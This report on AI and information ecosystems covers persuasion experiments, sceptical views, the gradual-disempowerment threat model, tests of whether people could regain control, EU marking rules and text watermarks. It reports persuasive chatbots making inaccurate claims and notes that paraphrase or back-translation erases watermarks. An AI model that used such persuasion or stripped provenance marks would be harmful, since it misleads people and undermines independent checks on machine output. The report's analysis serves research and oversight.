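| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

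The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same study, while the other rows use an average across studies. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims. This matters more for loss of control than the size of the effect does, because people can't correct errors they don't notice.

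In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21p compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers increased it by 7p. This shows that AI can change behaviour as well as stated opinions, although giving away part of a small bonus is an easy decision. The canvassers might have raised more if they had been talking rather than typing.

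In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among respondents who had discussed policies five to ten months earlier, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance. In the donation study, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

Other experiments found no such advantage for AI. In two studies by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a campaign advertisement. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring nor interaction made AI messages clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The amount of text may partly explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole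 conversation, about as many as the AI in the 2026 experiments wrote in one reply. Chen and colleagues had also told it to listen and build rapport rather than concentrate on facts.

Telling people they are dealing with a machine doesn't seem to protect them from its influence. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was as persuasive when it identified itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports a similar result for a misleading article. A warning about AI made readers trust AI-generated information less in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's content reduced that influence more.

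### From the laboratory to the population

An experiment measures the effect on people who have the conversation, and most people never will. A rough estimate for a whole population is:

population effect = immediate effect × share of people reached × share of effect that lasts

To measure how hard it is to reach people, Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 Facebook and Instagram users an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot, and 73 of them, or 0.9%, wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiment, a conversation increased support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks.

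These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. They all assume that experimental results carry over to the general public and that nobody is arguing for the other side.

| Scenario | Immediate effect (points) | Share reached | Share lasting | Population effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement invites people to chat | 13 (measured) | 0.9% (measured) | 38% (measured after five weeks) | 0.04 |
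| Every chatbot used for election information favours one candidate | 2.5 (assumed, from trials that found 2 to 3) | 8% (Pew Research Center's survey figure) | 33% (measured after a month) | 0.07 |
| Half of adults have one persuasive conversation about a policy | 12.9 (measured) | 50% (assumed) | 14% (measured after five to ten months) | 0.9 |
| Half of adults have such conversations so often that the effect never fades | 12.9 (measured) | 50% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 6.5 |

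The first result is a share of people, about four in every 10,000. Chen and colleagues calculate that an advertisement reaching 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes, which could matter in a very close race but would not transform public opinion. The other results are points on an opinion scale, so they don't translate directly into votes. The second scenario also requires companies to slant every answer, but ChatGPT almost never named a preferred candidate before the 2026 midterms.

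Reach and duration matter far more than whether the AI persuades better than a skilled human. Increasing reach from 0.9% to half the population multiplies the effect by more than 50, while the AI's immediate effect was less than twice that of an elite debater. The least certain number is the 100% in the last row, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Someone who asks an assistant about politics every week for years might keep shifting their views in the same direction, or their views might stop shifting after the first few conversations. An experiment that followed regular users for a year would be more informative than another contest with debaters.

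Cost comparisons also depend heavily on assumptions. Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional video advertisements. But they assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in the experiment, and that videos would keep only 1% of their experimental effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed, and the median was 14%. Using the median, conventional advertising would cost about $7 per voter persuaded, making it cheaper than chatbots.

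### The sceptics' case

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because demand limits how far misinformation spreads. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few. A small, very active group consumed most of them, largely because its members distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan. If those people can already find all the false stories they want, and everyone else gets news from a few mainstream outlets, producing more will have little effect.

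They also doubted that better fakes would matter much, because Photoshop already allowed convincing ones and reliable publishers could use AI to improve their own work. Reliable content is so much more common that misinformation's appeal would have to increase 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance between the two. They argued that the main obstacle to personalised messages was the cost of reaching people, which cheaper writing does not reduce.

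Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested similar ideas against the elections of 2024. Their review, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, covers every case in WIRED magazine's database. Half of the cases were not meant to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made each of the 39 deceptive items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. A separate count of misinformation about the American election found that "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

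The review acknowledges that entries may be missing. A list of known deepfakes can't include those that nobody recognised, and private conversations with chatbots rarely end up in such a database. Still, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) also concluded that the large effects people had predicted for 2024 did not happen.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for the limited use of deceptive deepfakes. It found that political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because a hidden attack could bring legal trouble or damage their reputation. If this is right, deceptive deepfakes could become more common wherever those risks decreased, even if demand for misinformation stayed the same.

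Several of the sceptics' premises have held up well. Attention is still limited, reaching people is still difficult, and the experiments confirm that personalisation adds little. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) restated the sceptical case in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, after the main persuasion experiments had appeared. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to achieve. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 supports their view on lasting change. They make exceptions for groups with few resources, which AI helps to produce more material, and for governments that could build their preferred narratives into models.

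The premise that persuasion is always weak has less support. Kapoor and Narayanan thought it would be extremely hard to convince people of false information that goes against their views. But in the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. This shows that people are willing to move away from their own side's position when they get a long, detailed argument. It doesn't directly refute Kapoor and Narayanan, because the AI was arguing for a policy, often with accurate claims, and not for a specific falsehood.

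The demand argument, that people who see false claims have mostly gone looking for them, also works less well for assistants than for social media. Someone who asks an assistant when to register to vote wants the right date but may get a wrong one. Simon, Altay and Mercier set such errors aside, partly because they saw no clear way for well-intentioned users' mistakes to spread and harm society. They also considered it entirely speculative that chatbots would build relationships with people to mislead them. Hackenburg and colleagues have since cited reports that campaigns and covert operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, though these reports are not evidence that the conversations work.

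### Influence that nobody intended

A company can mislead people without trying to. Vargiu and Nai note that in the election trials, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones, even though the researchers had instructed all of them to stick to facts.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a large test of how AI assistants answer everyday news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31% and major problems with accuracy in 20%. The accuracy figure is the most relevant to false beliefs, because an answer with a missing or wrong link may still be correct. Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences,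 and the products have changed since, so the figures are best treated as a baseline for repeating the test.

Even an accurate error rate doesn't measure how an assistant affects what users believe. Users may spot a mistake, forget it or never rely on it, and an assistant that makes some mistakes may still teach people more than it misleads them. In 2026, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported that talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Studies should therefore test what users believe after using an assistant, as well as whether each answer was correct.

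People who use the same model may also start to write or think alike. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an autocomplete writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Those participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their opinions in a later survey shifted towards it.

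In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas higher on average, but those stories were also more alike. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept help that made the collection less varied. Dolezal and colleagues' finding that online writing is becoming narrower in meaning fits this pattern, but many other things on the web changed over the same period.

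Similar prose does not prove similar opinions, since two people can use the same assistant to polish opposite arguments. Ordinary persuasion experiments can miss opinions converging because they compare averages. If three people rate a policy at 20, 50 and 80, and later at 40, 50 and 60, the average is still 50 but the range has shrunk from 60 points to 20. To detect this, researchers could randomly assign people to use one assistant, several or none for a few months, then compare how widely opinions vary within each group. If opinions narrowed as much among people using several assistants as among people using one, switching providers would do little to restore the variety.

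## Testing whether people could take control back

Machines could change many people's opinions without anyone losing control, as long as people could find out and undo the change. Chin and colleagues mention a proposal to judge a loss of control by its severity and its persistence. Most of the figures so far, such as the share of articles that machines write, measure severity at best. Persistence depends on how fully and quickly people could return to information they produce and check themselves, and on how much money and effort that would take.

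Researchers can measure reversibility by testing whether people notice errors without help from the models that made them, how long corrections take, whether enough people still produce information, and whether an institution can switch its software off and still do its work. A society can pass one of these four tests and fail another. For example, a newspaper might spot its AI assistant's mistake within minutes but have no reporter left to find out what happened.

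### Noticing errors without the same models

An editor who asks one assistant to check another's article may get much less protection than two checks should give. Suppose each check misses a share *m* of the errors, and *ρ* measures how far the misses coincide, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical):

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each check misses 20% of errors, two unrelated checks together miss only 4%. If the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0.5, they miss 12%, and if *ρ* is 1, they miss 20%, so the second check adds nothing. Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

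The best way to measure whether people could take control back would be to plant errors. Airports already test security screeners this way, inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and recording how many they catch. A newsroom or ministry could put false figures into draft reports and randomly assign staff to check them either with their usual assistants or with only archives, telephone calls and their own knowledge. The second group's catch rate would show how well people could manage without the assistants. If it fell from year to year while the first group's held steady, people would be losing the ability to notice errors that the assistants miss.

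The European broadcasters' 2025 audit comes closest to such a series. Journalists found significant problems in 45% of AI assistants' answers, which shows that trained people with enough time can still judge those answers independently. Ordinary users may find this much harder, as participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments did.

### How long correction takes

A correction is useful only if it arrives while people are still paying attention. Suppose interest in a false story halves every day. The share of all readings that happen before a correction on day *t* is:

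share = 1 − 0.5^t

A correction issued after an hour comes too late for 3% of readings, after a day for 50%, and after three days for 88%. Attention fades much faster in financial markets, so the White House's quick denial of the tariff rumour in April 2025 still came too late for many traders. The share of readings that happen before the correction is therefore a better indicator than the delay in hours.

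The average delay is also misleading if it covers only corrected errors. A newspaper that stopped correcting its difficult mistakes would appear to have become faster. Researchers can avoid this by taking errors from an independent audit, following each one for a year and counting those still uncorrected.

Nobody seems to publish data over time on how quickly errors in news are corrected. Wikipedia is the best substitute, because it keeps a public, timed record of every edit. For AI assistants, outsiders could ask each one the same questions every day and record when a known false answer disappears. A company can correct an answer for all its users overnight, but users who saw the old answer usually don't hear about the change.

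### Whether people still produce enough

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, shows the steepest decline. Its users asked over 100,000 questions a month just before ChatGPT appeared and well under 10,000 a month by the end of 2025. To estimate how much of the early fall was due to ChatGPT, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the site with similar ones in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful. They estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT had reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% within six months.

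Stack Overflow's decline does not prove that programmers know less, since they may be getting better help than before. But it hurts error correction as well as human production. Any expert who sees a wrong answer on the site can correct it for later readers, whereas nobody else sees a wrong answer in a private chat.

Wikipedia has held up much better. About 40,000 people make at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia, down from a peak of over 50,000 in 2007, and most of that fall happened long before language models. But in October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers. If the foundation is right, the number of new editors should fall before the total does.

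Journalism was also shrinking before AI. According to Pew Research Center, American newsrooms employed about 114,000 people in 2008 and 85,000 in 2020, a fall of about 2.4% a year. Forecasters should treat that rate as the baseline.

None of these numbers shows how much human production is enough. Ten reporters in one capital city help less than one in each of ten towns, because people can only check a claim if somebody independent has looked into it. A better series would randomly sample towns and subjects each year and count those where at least one person still gathers original information.

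### Working with the software switched off

An institution's fallback is easy to express as a number:

retained capacity = correct work done per day without the software ÷ correct work done per day with it

Suppose a benefits office decides 400 claims a day with its software and 100 without it, so it retains 25% of its capacity when the software is off. Ten working days without the software leave a backlog of 3,000 claims. If the office can handle 40 extra claims a day once the software is back, clearing the backlog takes another 75 working days. Managers facing that delay would probably keep a faulty system running while someone tried to repair it.

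Wikipedia had a real test of this kind in early 2011, when ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism, broke down four times for days or weeks. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that volunteers eventually undid the damage but took nearly twice as long as usual. They succeeded because they had the right skills and tools, were still patrolling the site every day, and could see which edits were new.

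Skills can fade quickly in people who are still in their jobs. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Even so, an office that still employs its human experts may no longer be able to work without AI, and only a timed exercise will show whether it can. Annual exercises in a few courts, statistical offices and newsrooms would probably reveal more about control than any existing data series.

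### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues give the main argument for expecting people to fail these tests eventually. In a shortened form it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
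3. AI can replace much of that work and thought, so people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, even if no machine ever planned it.

The most original idea, in the second premise, is that a government that needs taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough people willing to supply them, even if it cares little for their opinions. As support, Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which fund themselves from oil or similar income and tend to depend less on their citizens.

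There is some evidence that the same applies to information. In 2009, Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin found that the media are less free in countries with more oil, especially in dictatorships. They proposed that a ruler without oil needs a productive economy, and so needs honest reporting to learn which officials are doing their jobs badly. If this is right, AI could weaken press freedom even without fake news, by giving rulers another way to monitor officials. The explanation is hard to prove, though, because oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways.

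The third premise is only partly true of information. An assistant can replace a person who summarises a council meeting, but somebody or something still has to attend it. The companies that make assistants therefore still need facts gathered by people, although they may not have to pay for them. Publishers also depend on human readers as long as advertisers want human customers. The need for people has fallen most in routine writing and in reading documents, where software can now do most of the work.

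An information source can need people less without serving them worse. Public broadcasters and Wikipedia, which were never built to earn money from their audiences, rely on charters, donations and volunteers' rules. Such explicit controls can also work on AI text, as when Seeking Alpha enforced its ban. They depend on someone noticing a problem and having the authority to act, so they are weakest against harms spread across thousands of sites.

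The fourth premise has experimental support, because training a chatbot to be more persuasive made it less accurate. The fifth is harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to control another can shift the problem from one to the other. For instance, a government that polices AI text to protect the culture also gains power over what citizens read. This is a good reason to examine who enforces a remedy, but it does not show that remedies usually backfire.

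Even if all five premises are true, people could still retain enough skill to recover, so the word "permanently" in the conclusion needs separate support. Sahoo (2026) tries to provide it with a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In it, institutions spend their money on visible crises, experts leave, and once human capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it competes for funds with the next crisis and the machines. The simulated institutions reach that threshold in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These numbers follow from assumptions, including the threshold itself, not measurements of real institutions. Switch-off exercises would show whether anything like the threshold exists.

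### Resistance and differences between countries

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out most of what societies do when a technology hurts them. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and treat the public as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Writers Guild of America, which went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

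He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and under different rules. This objection is strong for information ecosystems, because a country that kept its reporters and statisticians could show others what they had lost and help them rebuild.

The objection about feedback is a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks between the state, the economy and culture, and they expect societies to develop what they call cultural antibodies to new risks. They claim that these responses will be too slow or will backfire. Resistance can also fail, and Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Some of the mechanisms he describes support the pessimists' case. One is technological lock-in, in which sunk costs and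 routines make early choices hard to undo. He also imagines a bloc of people who would defend AI because their jobs depend on it. His paper gives reason to think that conflict and reversals are more likely, but it does not estimate how often the resistance would win.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to transform society about as slowly as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and working methods around them. They argue that a capable model likewise changes little until people build products on it, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Safety rules slow this process most where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have time to adapt, and that much of human work will become supervising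 AI.

The evidence on how fast AI is spreading through information ecosystems is mixed. Machine-written text went from almost nothing to about half of new articles in little more than two years, far faster than electrification spread. But only 10% of people get news from a chatbot each week, and agents handle about 1% of the work that people could give them. AI seems to spread quickly where people don't need permission to use it and mistakes do the publisher little harm, and slowly where someone is answerable for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that cheap articles nobody reads are a poor measure of social change.

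Their argument is less reassuring about supervision. Having time to adapt won't help much if supervisors check AI output with other AI, or lose the skills that made them good judges. The planted-error and switch-off tests would therefore be useful to both sides.

### Spam, content farms and regained control

Email spam is probably the best historical case of people regaining control of a medium. By around 2010, spam made up nearly 90% of all email, by some estimates. It still makes up roughly half, but most people see very little of it. Email providers trained filters on messages that users had marked as junk, and later required large senders to prove which domain they were writing from. Network operators also cut off companies that hosted spammers. When they disconnected one such company, McColo, in November 2008, worldwide spam fell by more than half overnight, though it recovered within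 months.

Search engines offer a faster example. In February 2011, Google changed its ranking to demote content farms, which then paid people small sums to write huge numbers of shallow articles. The change noticeably affected about 12% of US searches, and some of the largest farms never recovered.

Both cases support the critics' view that a medium can recover while junk remains plentiful. But people recovered by relying on more automation. They could also recognise spam, whereas a reader who believes a false answer won't report it. In search, one company made the decision, so the public benefited without having much control.

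### What each side should expect to see

If the critics are right, bad results on the four tests should provoke a response that later improves the results. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the results should get worse even after people notice the problem. A single bad year fits both views, so the years after a scandal are more informative.

| Series | Gradual disempowerment | The critics |
|---|---|---|
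| Planted errors that people catch without AI | Fall steadily, most among heavy users of assistants | Dip, then recover as employers train and test staff |
| Share of readings before a correction | Rises, especially on subjects without reporters | Rises with each new tool, then falls as institutions adapt |
| Towns and subjects with an original human source | Decline even where the public wants more coverage | Decline in some countries but hold steady or recover in others |
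| Capacity retained with software off | Falls until institutions stop testing it | Levels off because courts, insurers or regulators demand a fallback |

Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies slow change in all four series, while Jedlička's implies sudden changes and wide differences between countries.

### Marking duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to help people recognise machine output. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026. The best-known change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment delayed the transparency duties in Article 50 much less, and as of December 2026 all of them apply.

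| Duty | Who must comply | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in text, images, audio and video | Providers of systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marks | Providers of systems launched earlier | 2 December 2026 |
| Visibly label deepfakes | Companies and professionals who publish them | 2 August 2026 |
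| Visibly label AI text on matters of public interest | Companies and professionals who publish it without real human review | 2 August 2026 |

The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) sets out the two dates for marking. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* confirms that the grace period covered only marking, not the other transparency duties. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the duties, which the European Commission stresses are mandatory. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July.

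Under the EU rules, publishers do not have to label an AI-written article if a person has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that a check of spelling, grammar or formatting would not qualify. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies that sign the code may rely on their existing review procedures. The exception sensibly gives more weight to who is responsible for an article than to how it was produced. But readers cannot see whether a review was thorough, so the number of labelled articles will be a poor measure of how much AI text newspapers publish.

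Enforcement may be the weak point. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator's mandate to check marking expires on 31 December 2026, when the regulator merges into a new agency. Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026) reports that the new agency's instructions don't mention supervision under the AI Act.

### How well watermarks work

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice. At each step, a language model has several plausible next words. The watermarking software uses a secret key to make some of them slightly more likely, and a detector with the same key can later recognise the pattern.

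The law seems to have made companies watermark AI-generated text, which they had avoided doing. By August 2024, OpenAI had had a working text watermark for about a year without releasing it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. Competition was one likely reason. Willison (2024), quoting the same report, notes that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed in 2023 said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. A rule that binds every company removes much of that disadvantage. OpenAI introduced its watermark in autumn 2026, but only for users in the EU, whereas Anthropic marks the output of its newer models everywhere.

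Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* reports that OpenAI's own tests show the watermark is fragile. The detector recognises about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly three paragraphs) and about 80% of passages half as long. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cuts detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cuts it to 17%. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) adds that translating a text into another language and back, or having a free model reword it, practically erases the pattern.

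Researchers might hope to use watermarks to measure the production share. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of the AI text on a set of websites comes from systems that mark it. Half of that is unedited, and publishers have replaced a tenth of the words in the rest:

share detected = 60% × (0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 66%) ≈ 47%

A scan for watermarks would miss more than half of the AI text, mainly because much of it was never watermarked. Watermark counts would give only a lower bound on the amount of AI text. They could still be a useful check on the detectors described earlier, since they do not depend on how human a model's prose sounds.

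A watermark can also appear on text written by a person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a text may carry one even if its author used Claude only to proofread, format or translate it. Teachers and editors who treated the watermark as proof that AI wrote a text would wrongly accuse some people.

For now, most people can't check whether a text is machine-made, because OpenAI lets only approved researchers and specialist organisations use its detector. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that the former OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson welcomed the Act but was disappointed that the public lacks effective detection tools. A public detector would also help forgers, who could edit a text until the watermark disappeared. But while companies control access to the detectors, the public has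 to rely on the makers of the models to identify machine-made texts, which makes it harder to notice errors independently.

### Labels, credentials and limits on crawlers

Provenance labels for images and video are in much wider use. The C2PA standard attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited, which shows whether anyone has tampered with it. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* reports that YouTube uses these records and hidden watermarks to label AI videos even when the uploader doesn't disclose them. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos. That is strong evidence of use, but the total includes videos that creators labeled themselves and doesn't show what share of AI videos went untagged.

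Labels show where something came from, not whether it is true. In the experiments described earlier, telling people that a chatbot was an AI or that an article was AI-generated hardly reduced its influence on them. Labels are likely to help most with faked photographs and recordings, where knowing the origin is enough to show that they are fake, and much less with a fluent but mistaken summary.

Proof of personhood certifies people instead of content. The best-known scheme, World, scans people's irises and gives each person a single digital credential. It has verified more than ten million people, less than 1% of internet users, and authorities in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered it to stop collecting scans. Such a credential could limit each person to one comment in a public consultation, which would have helped in the net neutrality case, but it can't show that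 the person wrote the comment. The existing trade in survey accounts also suggests that some people would rent out their credentials.

Limits on crawlers are already common. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that within a year, websites had closed off at least 28% of the best-maintained sources in a widely used collection of training text. They mostly used robots.txt, a file in which websites can ask crawlers to stay away but cannot stop them. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for access, reported that AI bots ignored such requests about 13% of the time in the second quarter of 2025. Technical blocks work better, and Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025.

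Blocking AI crawlers gives publishers a chance to demand payment, which could keep reporters employed, but it could equally leave AI assistants with worse sources. The number of sites that block crawlers doesn't show which is happening. A more useful indicator is whether publishers that sign licensing deals hire more reporters than similar publishers that don't.

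## Judging the forecasts made so far

The target dates of several well-known forecasts about automated information have passed, but most of the forecasts were too vague to score properly. People still quote them as evidence that machines are taking over on schedule. Checking a forecast means finding what the forecaster first wrote, working out the reasoning behind it, and setting the resolution criteria (the source, definition, threshold and date that decide whether it came true). It is safe to look at the outcome only after these steps, because anyone who already knows the outcome can usually find a reading of a vague forecast that fits it.

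### Scoring a forecast

In 2018, a group of researchers bet drinks on whether, by the end of the year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than two million views before someone debunked it. No such video appeared. Because the bet set a view threshold and a deadline, everyone could agree on who had won.

When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question:

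Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave a probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For a set of questions, the score is the average.

A low score is sometimes easy to get. Suppose a forecaster knows only that about one alarming prediction in 20 comes true, and gives each of 20 predictions a 5% chance. If one of them comes true:

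average = (19 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 20 = 0.0475

A Brier score can look excellent even when the forecaster had no idea which prediction would come true, so it means little until someone compares it with the score of a simple rule on the same questions.

When a forecaster gives a date, the error is the forecast date minus the actual date, in years. A positive error means the event came sooner than expected.

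None of the five forecasts examined below included a probability, so none has a Brier score. A forecaster who wrote that an event "will" happen might have given it a 55% chance or a 99% chance. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.30 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

### The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026

The most quoted forecast in this field comes from *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency. It states that, according to experts, as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026. The report defines synthetic media as media generated *or manipulated* with AI. Europol did no research of its own on the number. Its footnote cites one book, Nina Schick's *Deepfakes* (2020), and gives no page.

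Schick's other work from around that time contains a narrower claim. In *We need to talk about data*, an article for an accountants' institute, apparently from 2020, she reported that some experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, which she called ambitious. In an interview published the following spring, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she gave the figure as up to 90% of audiovisual content by the end of the decade. She called it "a really punchy stat" and put more weight on the trend.

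| Date | Where it appeared | Share | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | Schick's article | 90% | Online video | 2025 to 2027 |
| April 2021 | Schick's interview | Up to 90% | Audiovisual content | End of the decade |
| 2022 | Europol | As much as 90% | Online content | 2026 |
| May 2023 | World Economic Forum | As much as 90% | Online content | 2026 |
| October 2025 | Axios | 90% | Online content | 2026 |

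Europol may have taken its date from Schick's article, since it is the middle of the range given there. The book may also have contained a broader claim than the article. Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, a page from a speakers' agency, describes the book as predicting that AI would generate over 90% of online content by 2030. If that description is accurate, Europol kept the book's scope but made the date four years earlier.

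The claim also gained authority as it spread. The World Economic Forum's *How can we combat the worrying rise in the use of deepfakes* (2023) attributed it to "researchers", although it was not based on research. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) presented it as an estimate that AI *would* generate 90% of content, without the original qualifiers "as much as" and "may".

Schick did not name her experts in the article or the interview. One candidate is Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, which sells software for making AI videos. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. Schick praised Synthesia in the 2021 interview, and her agency lists the company among those she advises. This does not prove that he was her source, but his prediction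 shows that such numbers were circulating among people with a commercial interest in synthetic video. Riparbelli now writes that the current share is hard to measure but will get close to 95% "in the coming years", so his forecast no longer has a date by which it can be checked.

As a forecast about text, the 90% claim was wrong. Machines write about half of new English articles, and studies of all web pages put their share at 10% to 24%. The forecast left only 10% for people, whose actual share is about five times that for new articles and more than seven times that for all pages.

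Europol's exact sentence is harder to refute, because an upper limit on what "may" happen is compatible with almost any outcome. The studies of text also don't measure video, which was the original subject. The claim could even be true if "manipulated" is read very broadly, since most phones now use AI to sharpen or brighten what their cameras record. But if all of that footage counted, the forecast would not help us judge whether people are losing control of anything.

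### The 99% scenario

An even larger number comes from the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, which develops scenarios for companies and governments. *What if 99% of the metaverse is made by AI?* (Hvitved, 2022) quotes Timothy Shoup, Hvitved's colleague at the institute, who would bet that if GPT-3 "gets loose", AI will generate 99% to 99.9% of the internet's content by 2025 to 2030. People who repeat the figure often leave out the condition. Hvitved wrote that trying to forecast a particular percentage would be futile.

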